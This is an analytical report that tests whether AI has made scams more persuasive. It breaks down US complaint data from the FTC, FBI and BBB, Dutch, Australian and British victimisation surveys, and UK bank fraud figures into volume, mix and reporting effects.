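The average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. This average covers all the scams Chainalysis tracks, including those with no known link to AI, so the rise is not enough to conclude that AI made victims pay more.

Asia Times also gives total receipts of $12 billion for 2024 and at least $14 billion for 2025. Dividing these totals by the average payments implies that the number of payments fell from about 15 million to about 5 million. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to exceed $17 billion as it identifies more wallets, but at the same average payment, $17 billion would still be only about 6 million payments. By this estimate, scams overall received fewer but larger payments in 2025. By contrast, the AI-linked scams received many more transfers than other scams, of about the same apparent size.

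A change in the mix of scams could account for much of the rise. Receipts from impersonation scams, in which the scammer poses as a company or an official, grew by more than 1,400%, and the average payment to them grew by more than 600%. Prosecutors in Brooklyn allege that scammers posed as staff of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and took nearly $16 million. The scammers had data on the exchange's customers, obtained through bribery. Such data would help them target people with a lot of cryptocurrency and make their calls more persuasive, so it could raise the average payment without AI.

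## What complaint databases record

Most of the large figures for money lost to scams in the United States are based on complaints. The main published collections come from the FTC, the FBI and the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of non-profits that handle complaints about businesses. Their databases cover the end of the scam funnel, since people who ignore a scam message seldom report it.

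### Who files, and what the databases contain

The FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network combines reports that people make directly to the FTC with reports that other organisations pass on. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* counts nearly 180 data sources. The BBB is one of them, so the two databases overlap. The FTC publishes breakdowns by type of scam, amount lost, contact method, payment method, age and state. Many reports are incomplete. Only 58% of fraud reports included the contact method, according to Experian's summary of FTC data, *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*.

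IC3 takes complaints from individuals and businesses about scams and other crimes, such as ransomware and data breaches. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), fraud makes up 45% of complaints and 85% of losses. Each complaint has one crime type, and analysts may correct the type or the loss. When people file more than once, the FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, but the extra complaints can stay in the count and lower the average loss per complaint.

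The BBB's Scam Tracker is a public website where people and businesses in the United States and Canada can report scams. Local BBB staff remove reports that don't appear to describe real scams, and the BBB's educational foundation analyses the rest. The BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* sorts more than 146,000 reports into 32 types and an "other" category.

| | Consumer Sentinel (FTC) | IC3 (FBI) | Scam Tracker (BBB) |
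|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in 2025 | 3 million about fraud | 1,008,597 | Over 146,000 |
| Reported losses in 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.877 billion | No headline total |
| Share of reports with a loss | 38% (2024) | Not among the headline figures | 39.8% |
| Main measure of loss size | Medians by contact method | Mean over all complaints | Median over reports with a loss |
| Messages sent, delivered or opened | Missing | Missing | Missing |
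| People who responded | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Scam Tracker's web traffic is the closest thing to a count of people at an earlier stage. The site had 3.25 million visitors in 2025, and 31% of those who answered a survey had come to check whether something was a scam. If that share held for all visitors, it would be about a million people, seven times the number of published reports. But these people were already suspicious enough to check.

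Different victims also report to different databases. IC3 received a third as many reports as the FTC but recorded larger total losses, partly because its total includes $3 billion from business email compromise. The median loss to investment scams on Scam Tracker was $5,000, while IC3's mean was about $118,500 per complaint. The mean is normally higher than the median for such losses, but even within the top tenth of Scam Tracker's investment losses, the median was only $82,100, so people with very large losses probably tend to report to IC3.

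### How much growth came from more complaints

Losses reported to IC3 rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.877 billion in 2025, and complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FTC's totals grew at a similar pace. It told Congress that it received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million. The table splits the growth in losses on the logarithmic scale introduced earlier.

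| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share of growth in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3 complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | 17% | 70% |
| IC3 losses per complaint | $19,300 | $20,700 | 7% | 30% |
| FTC fraud reports | 2.6 million | 3.0 million | 15% | About 60% |
| FTC losses per report | $4,800 | $5,300 | 10% | About 40% |

The FTC percentages are rough because the published counts are rounded, so extra reports could account for between 45% and 75% of the growth.

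In both databases, more than half of the increase probably came from a rise in the number of reports. More scam messages could explain that rise, but so could more persuasive messages or a greater willingness to complain.

Losses per complaint are just as ambiguous. The FBI's "average loss" of $20,699 is total losses divided by all complaints, including those from people who lost nothing. If fewer of those people complained, the average would rise even though no victim had lost more.

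The FTC's data allow a further step, because the agency has published the share of reports with a loss:

reported losses = reports × share of reports with a loss × mean loss per report with a loss

When the FTC (2025) announced its 2024 figures, it emphasised the share of reports that involved a loss, which had risen from 27% to 38%. Losses had risen by 25%, although the number of reports was stable.

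| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud reports | 2.6 million | 2.6 million | 3.0 million |
| Share with a loss | 27% | 38% | Not given in the testimony summary |
| Reported losses | $10.0 billion | $12.5 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Mean loss per report with a loss | About $14,200 | About $12,700 | Unknown |

Without knowing what share of the people reporting in 2025 had lost money, we can't tell whether losses per report rose that year because that share grew or because those who lost money lost larger sums.

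The change in 2024 looks like a persuasion effect. Reports with a loss rose from about 700,000 to 990,000, and reports without a loss fell from 1.9 million to 1.6 million, as if scammers got money from people who would previously have resisted. The mean loss fell by 11%, which could mean that many of the additional victims lost fairly small sums.

But the share of complaints that mention a loss also depends on who chooses to report. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites FTC data in which 51% of complaints from people aged 19 and under mentioned a loss, compared with 21% from people aged 80 and over. Teenagers may be easier to fool, or older people may be more willing to report a scam that failed. If older people became less willing to report failed scams, the overall share would rise even if scammers were no more successful.

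### The BBB Risk Index

The BBB Institute already uses a three-part measure that resembles a short version of the funnel. It ranks scam types with this formula:

risk index = exposure × susceptibility × (median loss for the type ÷ median loss for all scams) × 1,000

Exposure is a scam type's share of all reports, susceptibility is the share of its reports that mention a loss, and the median loss is calculated only from those reports. Investment and cryptocurrency scams ranked highest in 2025, with an index of 565. They made up only 1.4% of reports, but 77.4% of those reports mentioned a loss, and the median loss of $5,000 was 54 times the overall median of $93. Online purchase scams scored 185. They made up 28.4% of reports, and 89.3% of those mentioned a loss, but the median loss was only $68.

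The first two factors measure later stages than their names suggest. Someone who scrolls past an advertisement for a fake shop has been exposed to it, but appears in the index only if they report it, a limit the BBB Institute notes. The 89.3% for online purchases is therefore the share of people reporting these scams who lost money, not the share of everyone who saw a fake shop. People usually discover that a shop is fake when their order fails to arrive, and by then they have paid. The figure for phishing is 6.6%, partly because people can easily recognise a suspicious email and report it without losing anything.

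Exposure also can't show growth in scams overall, because the shares of all types add up to 100%. If every type of scam doubled, each one's exposure would stay the same. Unlike the factors in the funnel equation, the index's three factors don't multiply to the total loss, because the index uses medians.

| Scam Tracker | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports with a loss | 52.0% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
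| Median loss | $100 | $130 | $93 |

From 2023 to 2024, the share of reports that involved a loss fell by almost eight percentage points on Scam Tracker and rose by eleven in the FTC's data. Scammers can't have become both more and less persuasive in the same year, so at least one of these changes must be due to the kinds of scams reported or the people who reported them.

The number of Scam Tracker reports seems to have risen steeply in 2025. The BBB Institute doesn't give a total for 2024, but *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* started from 177,989 Scam Tracker reports dated February 2024 to October 2025. If the 146,000 reports in 2025 were spread evenly over the year, about 122,000 of the reports in that dataset date from 2025, leaving about 56,000 for the last eleven months of 2024. That suggests the monthly average more than doubled. The growth would be smaller if reports surged after October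 2025, or if the researchers' copy of the database lacked some of the older reports.

Advance-fee loan scams, in which the victim pays a charge for a loan that never arrives, show how such a surge can lower the share of reports with a loss. These scams rose from 1.7% to 4.1% of all reports, while the share of them with a loss fell from 30.1% to 6.7%. If the total number of reports doubled, the number of people who reported losing money to these scams barely changed, but about six times as many reported one without losing anything. The BBB Institute mentions thousands of reports about loan offers in the names of two lenders. A few huge, unsuccessful campaigns could produce this pattern, in which case messages rose while the payment rate fell. People looking up an unfamiliar lender and finding Scam Tracker among the results could also produce it.

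The share of Scam Tracker reports with a loss fell from 44.4% in 2024 to 39.8% in 2025, and roughly a third of that fall came from a change in the mix of scam types. If each type had kept its 2024 share, the 2025 mix would have produced an overall share of about 43%. The rest of the fall came from lower shares within types such as employment scams (from 17.2% to 13.3%) and phishing (from 10.6% to 6.6%).

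### A different mix of scams

The mix of crime types matters much more for IC3's losses, because the average loss varies widely between types. Complaints about investment fraud rose by 52% in 2025, from 47,919 to 72,984, but the mean loss per complaint fell by 14%, from about $137,100 to $118,500. Even at the lower figure, the additional complaints raised the overall average loss.

To measure the effect of the mix of crime types, we can multiply each type's 2025 complaints by its 2024 mean loss. The FBI's listed types cover about three quarters of complaints and 97% of losses in both years. For types listed in both years, the calculation gives $21.8 billion, compared with actual losses of $16.1 billion in 2024 and $20.3 billion in 2025. The total growth is then the product of three parts.

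| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Effect on IC3 losses |
|---|---|
| More complaints | +19% |
| A larger share of complaints about costly types | +14% |
| Lower mean loss per complaint within types | −7% |
| Total | +26% |

The rise in IC3's average loss therefore came entirely from the change in the mix of crime types. Within crime types, the average loss per complaint fell from a year earlier, with investment fraud accounting for most of the drop. Herley's model predicts this if cheaper conversations let scammers pursue people with less to lose. It could equally mean that more people reported small losses or failed attempts.

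Investment scams also accounted for about 65% of the increase in losses reported to the FTC. Losses to them rose from $5.7 billion to $7.9 billion. All other reported losses rose by about 18%, only slightly faster than the number of reports.

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* shows how much outcomes vary by tactic. The researchers grouped Scam Tracker reports into six tactics and compared the number of reports, the share with a loss (which they call the conversion rate) and the median loss. They first removed cases such as undelivered online purchases, so their shares aren't comparable with the BBB Institute's.

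Scams that impersonate companies or officials produced the most reports but had relatively low median losses. Nearly half of the reports of relationship scams, including romance scams and fake emergencies involving relatives, included a loss, the highest share of any type. Employment and extortion scams had fewer reports and a lower share with a loss, but the highest median losses. If employment scams replaced some relationship scams, the overall share of reports with a loss would fall and the typical loss would rise, even if both kinds were as persuasive as before.

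The same problem can occur within a single type of scam. In a sample of 500 employment scam reports, 27.4% of those involving unpaid work mentioned a loss, compared with 4.5% of those in which the victim only gave away personal information. If Scam Tracker's employment category contained only these two kinds of report, a fall in the unpaid-work kind from 55% to 38% of the total would by itself lower the share of reports with a loss from 17.2% to 13.3%, which is the entire fall in 2025.

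The researchers also looked for psychological techniques, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, in the text of the reports. Among 6,050 reports with a usable loss figure, each additional technique went with a 26% higher loss (95% interval 10% to 45%), after adjustment for the kind of scam and the length of the report. Complaint data contain little other evidence about persuasion. But a long scam gives the scammer time to use more techniques and collect more payments, so adding a technique to a given scam might not raise the loss.

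### Changes in who reports

An agency that starts collecting from a new source will record more scams even if scammers send no more messages than before. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that the network added 70 data sources in 2025. If those 70 are counted the same way as the network's total of nearly 180 sources, more than a third of its sources were new that year.

Many of the new sources dealt with a particular scam. By autumn 2025, the network had 44 sources of reports about unpaid-toll texts, from 34 states, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). The FTC was also starting to collect reports from courts, mostly about callers who pose as officials and claim the target has missed jury duty.

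Texts were the third most common contact method in the FTC's data in 2024, after email and phone calls, and the most common in 2025, with 411,424 reports. Some of that rise was probably real, since texts also grew from 9.8% to 14.9% of Scam Tracker reports, and the BBB Institute describes no comparable change in its sources. But the FTC's new sources include toll agencies, which receive many complaints from people who recognised the text as fake. Adding these sources could have raised the FTC's count of texts and lowered its share of reports with a loss. Comparing only the sources that contributed in both years would remove this effect, and the FTC already has the data to publish that comparison.

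Phishing complaints to IC3 fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported phishing losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. The mean loss per complaint therefore rose from $63 to about $1,130. Over the same two years, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, or from 1% of the total to 25%. Scammers are unlikely to have ignored older people in 2023, so it is more probable that different people filed complaints or that more of them filled in the optional age field. The rise in losses may also reflect a change in recording rather than more persuasive scams, since each complaint has only one crime type and a different sorting rule could move expensive cases into phishing.

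Reporting can also change without any new source or form. The FTC received about 5 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2021 fiscal year and about 48% fewer in the 2025 fiscal year. Judged by complaints alone, the number of calls nearly halved, but YouMail's estimate of US robocalls changed little over roughly the same period. The two series don't cover exactly the same calls, and the unwanted part of the robocall total may have shrunk.

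### Losses that nobody reports

*Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives low estimates of the share of victims who report, ranging from 2% to 6.7% and including the 4.8% that the FTC cited to Congress. When so few victims report, a small change in their willingness to do so has a large effect on the totals. An increase in the reporting rate from 4.8% to 5.6% would be enough to produce the 17% rise in IC3 complaints with no additional victims.

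A rise in the share of victims who complain would look like a volume effect in the complaint data. Suppose 100,000 people lose $1,000 each in both years, and the share who complain rises from 5% to 6%. Complaints go from 5,000 to 6,000 and reported losses from $5 million to $6 million, while the mean loss stays at $1,000. The logarithmic method would attribute all of the growth to the number of complaints, even though scammers had sent the same messages to the same people with the same results. News coverage of AI scams could raise the share who complain by making victims more aware that they had been scammed.

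The FTC has tried to correct for unreported losses. The Spokesman-Review reports that the agency's estimate for 2024 is as high as $195.9 billion, compared with $12.5 billion in complaints. At that upper estimate, only about 6% of the money lost appears in the database.

Any such estimate depends heavily on whether people with large losses report more often than others. Suppose $10 billion of the reported $12.5 billion came from large losses and $2.5 billion from small ones. If victims reported 5% of both, the true total would be $250 billion. If they reported 5% of the small losses and half of the large ones, it would be $70 billion. The reporting rate for large losses matters most because they make up most of the money, but a rate for all victims mainly reflects the far more numerous small losses.

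Adjusted totals also add no information about trends if the adjustment is the same every year. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true cost in 2025 was $148.2 billion, or 7.1 times the losses in IC3's data. The estimate rose by 25.8% in a year, almost the same as IC3's total, as it would if the group had multiplied both years by the same number. In that case, if victims reported a larger share of their losses, the estimate would count the increase as a rise in scams and multiply it by about seven.

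### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It recorded 22,364 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The average loss was about $39,900 per complaint, nearly twice the average across all complaints.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A victim may recognise a faked video of a celebrity, but can hardly tell whether an LLM translated a scammer's messages. Only 626 of 23,159 romance complaints (2.7%) mentioned AI, although every scam insider Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily. Most AI use in romance scams therefore probably never appears in a complaint. The FBI likewise thinks that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved.

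The label can also be too broad. A fake investment in an "AI trading bot" would presumably qualify, even if a person wrote every message. The BBB Institute ran into this problem when it searched Scam Tracker reports for AI-related words. The results included jobs that supposedly involved training AI systems, and may also have included ordinary chatbots and robocalls. The number of matches had risen notably, but it couldn't tell whether scammers were using AI more or people were talking about it more.

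The high average loss in AI-related complaints mostly reflects the type of scam. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, and its victims lose large sums with or without AI. The FBI gives a crime type for 13,496 of the AI-related complaints, and their mean loss was about $59,200, compared with $26,400 for all complaints with a listed type. If each of these AI-related complaints had involved the average loss for its type, the mean would have been $49,400. On a logarithmic scale, the type of scam explains about 78% of the gap.

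The remaining 22% doesn't point in a consistent direction.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Mean loss per complaint: mentioning AI | Mean loss per complaint: all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Phishing | 803 | $12,800 | $1,100 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Romance | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |

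Complaints that mention AI involved larger losses in investment fraud but smaller ones in romance and tech support scams, where a more persuasive conversation should also have helped the scammer. The figure for business email compromise comes from only 135 complaints, so a few large thefts could have produced it. People who lose a lot may also investigate the scam more and write longer complaints, which would give them more chances to mention AI. This could raise the average loss in AI-related complaints even if AI had no effect on how much people paid.

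There is no earlier figure to compare with the 22,364, and a higher one for 2026 would be hard to interpret because public attention to AI has grown along with its use. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, again about 7.1 times the FBI's figure. That multiplier may account for victims who never complained, but it can't account for those who complained without knowing that the scammer had used AI.

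## What population surveys and bank records measure

Complaint databases leave out most people who ignore a scam. A population survey samples everyone, including people who deleted the message or hung up, so it can estimate how many people scammers contact. Bank records cover the last stage, when victims pay. They contain payments and amounts, but almost nothing about what came before.

### Surveys that ask about contact

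The largest recent survey with questions on every stage is the *Veiligheidsmonitor 2025*, a safety survey by the Dutch statistics office, CBS. CBS invited about 615,000 people by letter, and 205,117 people aged 15 and over (33.4% of those invited) filled in the online questionnaire between 23 July and 10 October 2025. The questions cover the previous 12 months.

CBS first asks whether the respondent has ever received a call, email or other message that was "(probably)" from a scammer. People who received one in the past 12 months then say whether they fell for it. Those who did can tick what they did next, from clicking a link to paying money, and enter the amount. Money that a bank or insurer later refunded still counts as lost. In 2025, 74% of people had heard from a likely scammer, 2% had fallen for a scam and 0.9%, or about 133,000 people, had lost money.

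The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* (2023) uses different stages, counting people as exposed to a scam if they received an unsolicited offer or request and read, viewed or listened to it. Exposure therefore comes after the opening stage of the funnel, while the Dutch question covers any message received. People "responded" if they then asked for more information, gave money or personal details, or opened a link. In 2021–22, 65% of people were exposed and 2.7% (552,000) responded. The Bureau interviewed 23,949 people aged 15 and over by telephone across the year, asking each about the 12 months before the interview (*Personal Fraud methodology*, 2023).

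In its main fraud estimates, the Crime Survey for England and Wales counts a phishing email as fraud only if the recipient responded or did something the scammer intended, such as clicking a link, according to ONS guidance. ONS's *Phishing attacks* (2022) draws on separate questions about phishing messages. Eastern Eye's *Half of adults in England and Wales receive 'phishing' messages* reports that half of adults had received one, based on results for the year ending March 2022. Tech Monitor reports that 3% of recipients replied or clicked, and that about 11% of those gave up personal information. At these rates, of every 10,000 adults, 5,000 received a message, 150 responded and about 17 gave up personal information.

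| | CBS, 2025 | Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2021–22 | ONS, year to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted or exposed | 74% | 65% | 50% |
| Responded | 2% ("fell for it") | 2.7% | About 1.5% |
| Response rate (share of people contacted) | 2.7% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Next stage | 0.9% lost money | No scam losses in the release | About 0.2% gave personal information |

The Australian and Dutch response rates measure different behaviour, though they look similar. Someone who clicked a link and then closed the page counts as having responded under the Australian definition, but might not say in the Dutch survey that they "fell for" anything. The Australian figures also include buying and selling scams, which CBS puts in a separate category.

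The British figures are now more than four years old. The announcement of *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales appendix tables* (2026) set a release date of 22 October 2026 for the newest Crime Survey tables. It describes data on incidents and victims but doesn't mention people who received a message and ignored it.

In an older American study, from 2019, the FINRA Foundation, an investor education charity, and the BBB surveyed people who had reported scams to Scam Tracker, whether or not they had lost money. This let them compare victims with people who had resisted a scam, without surveying the whole population. But everyone in the sample had chosen to file a report, so the results can't show what share of the people scammers contact lose money.

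### Two years of Dutch data

The Dutch survey is the best of these for comparing years because CBS barely changed the questionnaire between 2021 and 2025 and its samples are very large. *Veiligheidsmonitor 2023* had over 180,000 respondents. That year, CBS found that 65% had heard from a likely scammer, 2% had fallen for the scam and 0.8% had lost money.

| Share of people | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
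| Heard from a likely scammer | 65% | 74% |
| Fell for it | 2% | 2% |
| Lost money | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Response rate (fell for it ÷ contacted) | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Payment rate (lost money ÷ fell for it) | 40% | 45% |
| Conversion rate (lost money ÷ contacted) | 1.23% | 1.22% |

The response and payment rates are too rough to compare, because the published 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. The 2025 response rate could therefore be anywhere from 2.0% to 3.4%. The conversion rate in the last row doesn't depend on the 2%, so it is more reliable.

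The share of people contacted by scammers grew by 14% and the share who lost money grew by about 12%, so the conversion rate (the share of those contacted who lost money) hardly changed. This looks like a volume effect, with more people losing money because scammers reached more people.

Sampling error alone could hide a fall of up to 8% or a rise of up to 6% in the conversion rate. Rounding in the published percentages adds even more uncertainty, and with both included, the rate could have fallen or risen by about a fifth. The survey is therefore good evidence that scams did not become twice as persuasive between 2023 and 2025, but they could have become 10% or 15% more persuasive without the change showing in these figures.

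A larger sample would not be enough to rule out two other explanations. The survey records whether people received at least one scam message, not how many they received. If the average recipient got twice as many messages in 2025 as in 2023 and the conversion rate per person stayed the same, each message was only about half as effective. Volume would then have grown by far more than 14%, and persuasiveness would have fallen.

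Alternatively, scammers may have contacted the same share of people in both years while the public became better at recognising scams, which would lead more people to answer yes to the first question. The 12% rise in victims would then need another cause, possibly more persuasive messages. A mail provider's count of delivered scams over the same two years would help settle this, because it doesn't depend on whether recipients recognise them.

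In even years, CBS also runs a companion survey that covers online crime in more depth. The most recent is *Online Veiligheid en Criminaliteit 2024*, and the next edition is for 2026.

### More exposure and fewer responses in Australia

The Australian survey recorded a much larger change just before ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–21 and 2021–22, the share of people exposed to scams rose from 55% to 65%, while the share who responded to one fell from 3.6% to 2.7%. Both changes were statistically significant.

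| | Exposed | Responded | Response rate (share of people exposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | 55% → 65% | 3.6% → 2.7% | 6.5% → 4.2% |
| Requests for information, or phishing | 34% → 44% | 1.0% → 0.8% | 2.9% → 1.8% |
| Buying or selling | 9.2% → 18% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 8.7% → 4.4% |

The raw counts give the same result. nestegg's *Over 2m Aussies fall victim to scams and fraud* reports that 11.1 million people were exposed to scams in 2020–21 and 723,000 responded. A year later, 2.1 million more people were exposed, but 171,000 fewer responded.

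Much of the extra exposure came by text message. The share of people who saw a scam text rose from 23% to 47%. The response rate could have fallen because the extra messages reached people less likely to respond, because people became warier, or both. The rate also fell within both scam types in the table, so a change in the mix of types can't explain all of the drop. The number of people who responded fell while volume rose sharply, which is inconsistent with the simple volume effect.

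The exposure figures stop just as LLMs were becoming widely available. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* (2024) reports that 2.5% of people responded to a scam in 2022–23, and the 2025 release reports 3.1% for 2023–24, but neither gives an exposure rate. This rise could therefore have come from more scams or more persuasive ones. Buying and selling scams, which rose from 1.0% to 1.4%, account for most of the increase. The response figure then fell to 2.7% in 2024–25, mainly because fewer people responded to phishing, according to the Bureau's *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud*.

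By contrast, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) found that the share of survey respondents who were victims of online fraud and scams rose from 9.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in 2025. The polling company Roy Morgan surveyed about 10,000 adult computer users online each year. With samples of that size, chance would seldom produce a rise of 1.4 percentage points.

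The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, since their periods overlap only partly and they define victims differently. The online survey's figure is about four times as high. People who fill in online surveys probably spend more time online than people who answer phone surveys, so they may also see more scams. But because two surveys of the same country differ on whether scams rose or fell, a small change in either one is weak evidence about AI.

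### What respondents forget, miss or leave out

People probably remember a loss better than a message they ignored. Someone who received one odd email eleven months ago may well say that no scammer has contacted them. Forgotten messages make the measured conversion rate from contact to loss too high. If 90% of Dutch people had really received a scam message in 2025, instead of 74%, the rate would be 1.0%, not 1.22%. This error matters less for trends if people forget at the same rate in each survey.

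Respondents can also misremember when an event happened. A person who lost money 14 months ago may remember it as within the past year and report it. CBS reduces this problem by offering "longer ago" as a separate answer, so people can still report older events.

In the Australian figures for 2021–22, 13.2 million people were exposed to scams, 552,000 responded and 12.3 million did not. The remaining roughly 350,000 apparently didn't know whether they had responded. If all of them had, the response rate would have been about 7% instead of 4.2%.

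Scams that the victim never recognises are a more serious problem for measuring persuasion. In the Dutch questionnaire, respondents who say they received no messages that were probably from a scammer skip the remaining questions on phishing. A victim who still believes that the fake charity was real, or that the investment was just unlucky, is therefore not counted under contact, response or loss. The Magic Cat victims who denied being tricked could be missing for the same reason.

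If a survey counts only victims who realise they were scammed, more believable scams could lower its count. Suppose 100,000 people lose money to scams in each of two years, but AI makes the stories more believable in the second year, and the share of victims who realise what happened falls from 90% to 75%. An otherwise perfect survey would find 90,000 victims in the first year and 75,000 in the second.

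Nonresponse may also bias the results. Two thirds of the people CBS invited didn't respond. The invitation asked them to log in to a website and offered a chance to win an Apple Watch or gift vouchers, so a cautious person could easily mistake it for a scam. CBS weights the answers by characteristics such as age and location, but it can't weight them by caution. If cautious people refuse more often, the survey will overstate how many people fall for scams.

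### Losses too rare for a sample

Surveys are better at counting victims than at estimating their total losses, because a few victims lose most of the money. Suppose 0.9% of adults lose €300 each in a year, and one adult in 10,000 loses €100,000. The small losses come to €2.70 per adult and the large ones to €10, so the rare cases account for nearly 80% of the total.

On average, a survey of 20,000 people would find two of the large losses. There is a 14% chance that it would find none, and the estimated total would then be €2.70 per adult instead of €12.70. If it found four, the estimate would be €22.70. Even with 200,000 respondents, chance could move the estimated total by about 35% in either direction, so a 20% rise in the true mean loss would be undetectable.

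The published surveys have the same limits. The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimates that 0.1% of people were victims of romance scams in 2021–22, but advises using the figure with caution. In the Dutch survey, 12% of phishing victims had lost money to investment fraud. That is only about 220 of 205,117 respondents, enough for a rough count of victims but not for a reliable mean loss.

The largest named group of Dutch victims, 17%, had called back an unknown number that turned out to be a premium-rate line. This scam involves no conversation and little text, so LLMs could hardly make it more persuasive. A count of all victims can therefore hide a change in the long scams where AI might matter most.

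### What banks count

Banks can measure payments from their own records, without relying on memory or a sample. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, reports fraud in two main categories. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, often with details obtained by phishing. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim sends the money. Romance, investment and fake invoice scams usually count as APP fraud if the victim pays by bank transfer.

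UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers 2025. *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* (Tennant, 2026) gives the report's totals for authorised push payment (APP) fraud as 248,070 cases and £576.4 million in losses. Payment Expert (2026) reports that APP losses rose by 19%, while unauthorised losses fell by 5% to £703.4 million even though the number of unauthorised cases rose.

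| | APP fraud | Unauthorised fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in 2025 | 248,070 | About 3.8 million |
| Losses in 2025 | £576.4 million | £703.4 million |
| Change in losses from 2024 | +19% | −5% |
| Mean loss per case | About £2,320 | About £185 |

(The number of unauthorised cases is the total of 4.06 million minus the APP cases.)

The growth in APP cases is less certain. Computer Weekly reports a 7% rise, but its total of more than 280,000 cases conflicts with the figure of 248,070. If the 7% is right, the mean loss per case rose by about 11%. On a logarithmic scale, the extra cases would then account for 39% of the growth in losses and the higher mean for 61%.

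The 2024 baseline is also unclear. A rise of 19% to £576.4 million implies losses of about £484 million in 2024, but Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* put that year's figure at "more than £450m". If the original figure was close to £450 million, losses grew by about 28%. UK Finance may have revised the earlier total or received data from more firms.

A higher mean loss per case could mean that scams became more persuasive, but the mix of scams also changed. Investment scams usually involve large sums, and losses to them rose by 40%, according to Tennant. To separate the two effects, we would need the mean loss for each type of scam in both years, as with the FBI's crime types.

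Unauthorised fraud followed the opposite pattern, with more cases and smaller losses. Payment Expert describes this as criminals targeting more victims for less money. That would be a volume effect, but banks may also have blocked stolen cards faster, which would lower the loss per case without any change in the criminals' methods.

UK Finance (2026) counts cases by the card or account defrauded, not by the person, so someone who gives a scammer details of three cards could add three cases. In the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Quarterly Update* (2024), the figures from Australia's financial sector count transactions, an even smaller unit, and the centre can't remove duplicates.

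Data for 2026 cover only part of the market. Open Banking (2026) monitors payments that customers start through the UK's system for linking bank accounts to other companies' apps and websites. In the first quarter, fraud cases became more frequent, and the average loss per case fell to £676. The average includes unauthorised fraud, which makes up just under a third of the cases, so it isn't comparable with UK Finance's £2,320.

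Banks know the date, amount and destination of each payment, so they could calculate median losses and count how often each victim paid. They can't see how many people received the scammer's first message or how many replied. Their records include some information about where scams began, and Computer Weekly reports that 66% of APP fraud started on social media.

### Refunds and blocked payments

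The number of cases in bank records also depends on whether victims contact their bank. Australia's survey can be used to estimate this effect because it asks people who responded to a scam whether they notified an authority or an authority notified them.

| | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded to a scam | 552,000 | 675,300 | 22% |
| Share in contact with a bank about it | 32.2% | 54.1% | 68% |
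| People a bank would know about | About 178,000 | About 365,000 | 106% |

The number of scam victims known to banks doubled, while the number of people who responded to scams rose by only 22%. On a logarithmic scale, more than 70% of the growth in the banks' count came from greater contact between banks and victims. The banks' counts alone would therefore greatly overstate the growth in scams. Part of the change may reflect better detection, since the figures include cases in which the bank contacted the customer first.

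UK victims gained a strong reason to contact their bank on 7 October 2024, when reimbursement for many APP scams became mandatory (Payment Systems Regulator, *APP Fraud Survey 2025*, 2025). If people now report small losses that they would previously have written off, the number of cases will rise and the mean loss will fall. The mean apparently rose in 2025, the first full year under the new rules, so either this effect was small or larger investment losses outweighed it.

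Refund figures use a different base from loss figures. Computer Weekly cites the regulator's finding that banks reimbursed 88% of APP victims in 2025, for a total of £173 million. That sum is only 30% of the £576.4 million in losses in UK Finance's data, so the 88% must apply to a narrower set of cases, presumably those the rules cover. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) calls its comparisons with 2024 indicative, because the earlier figures come from UK Finance and the two datasets differ.

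Payment checks have the opposite effect on the counts, because when a bank stops a transfer, no loss appears even though the scammer has already persuaded the victim. Suppose the invented scammer persuades 30 people to send $1,000 each, and banks stop 10 of the payments. The records show 20 cases and $20,000 in losses. The next year the scammer sends 50% more messages and persuades 45 people, but better checks stop 25 of the payments, so the records again show 20 cases and $20,000.

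To correct for this, we would need the number of scam payments that banks stopped. Payment Expert reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. But the share is 70p only if the amount attempted is the £1.68 billion plus the £703.4 million of unauthorised losses. Including APP losses would lower it to 57p. So the prevention figure seems to leave out scams in which the victim authorises the payment, where persuasion matters most.

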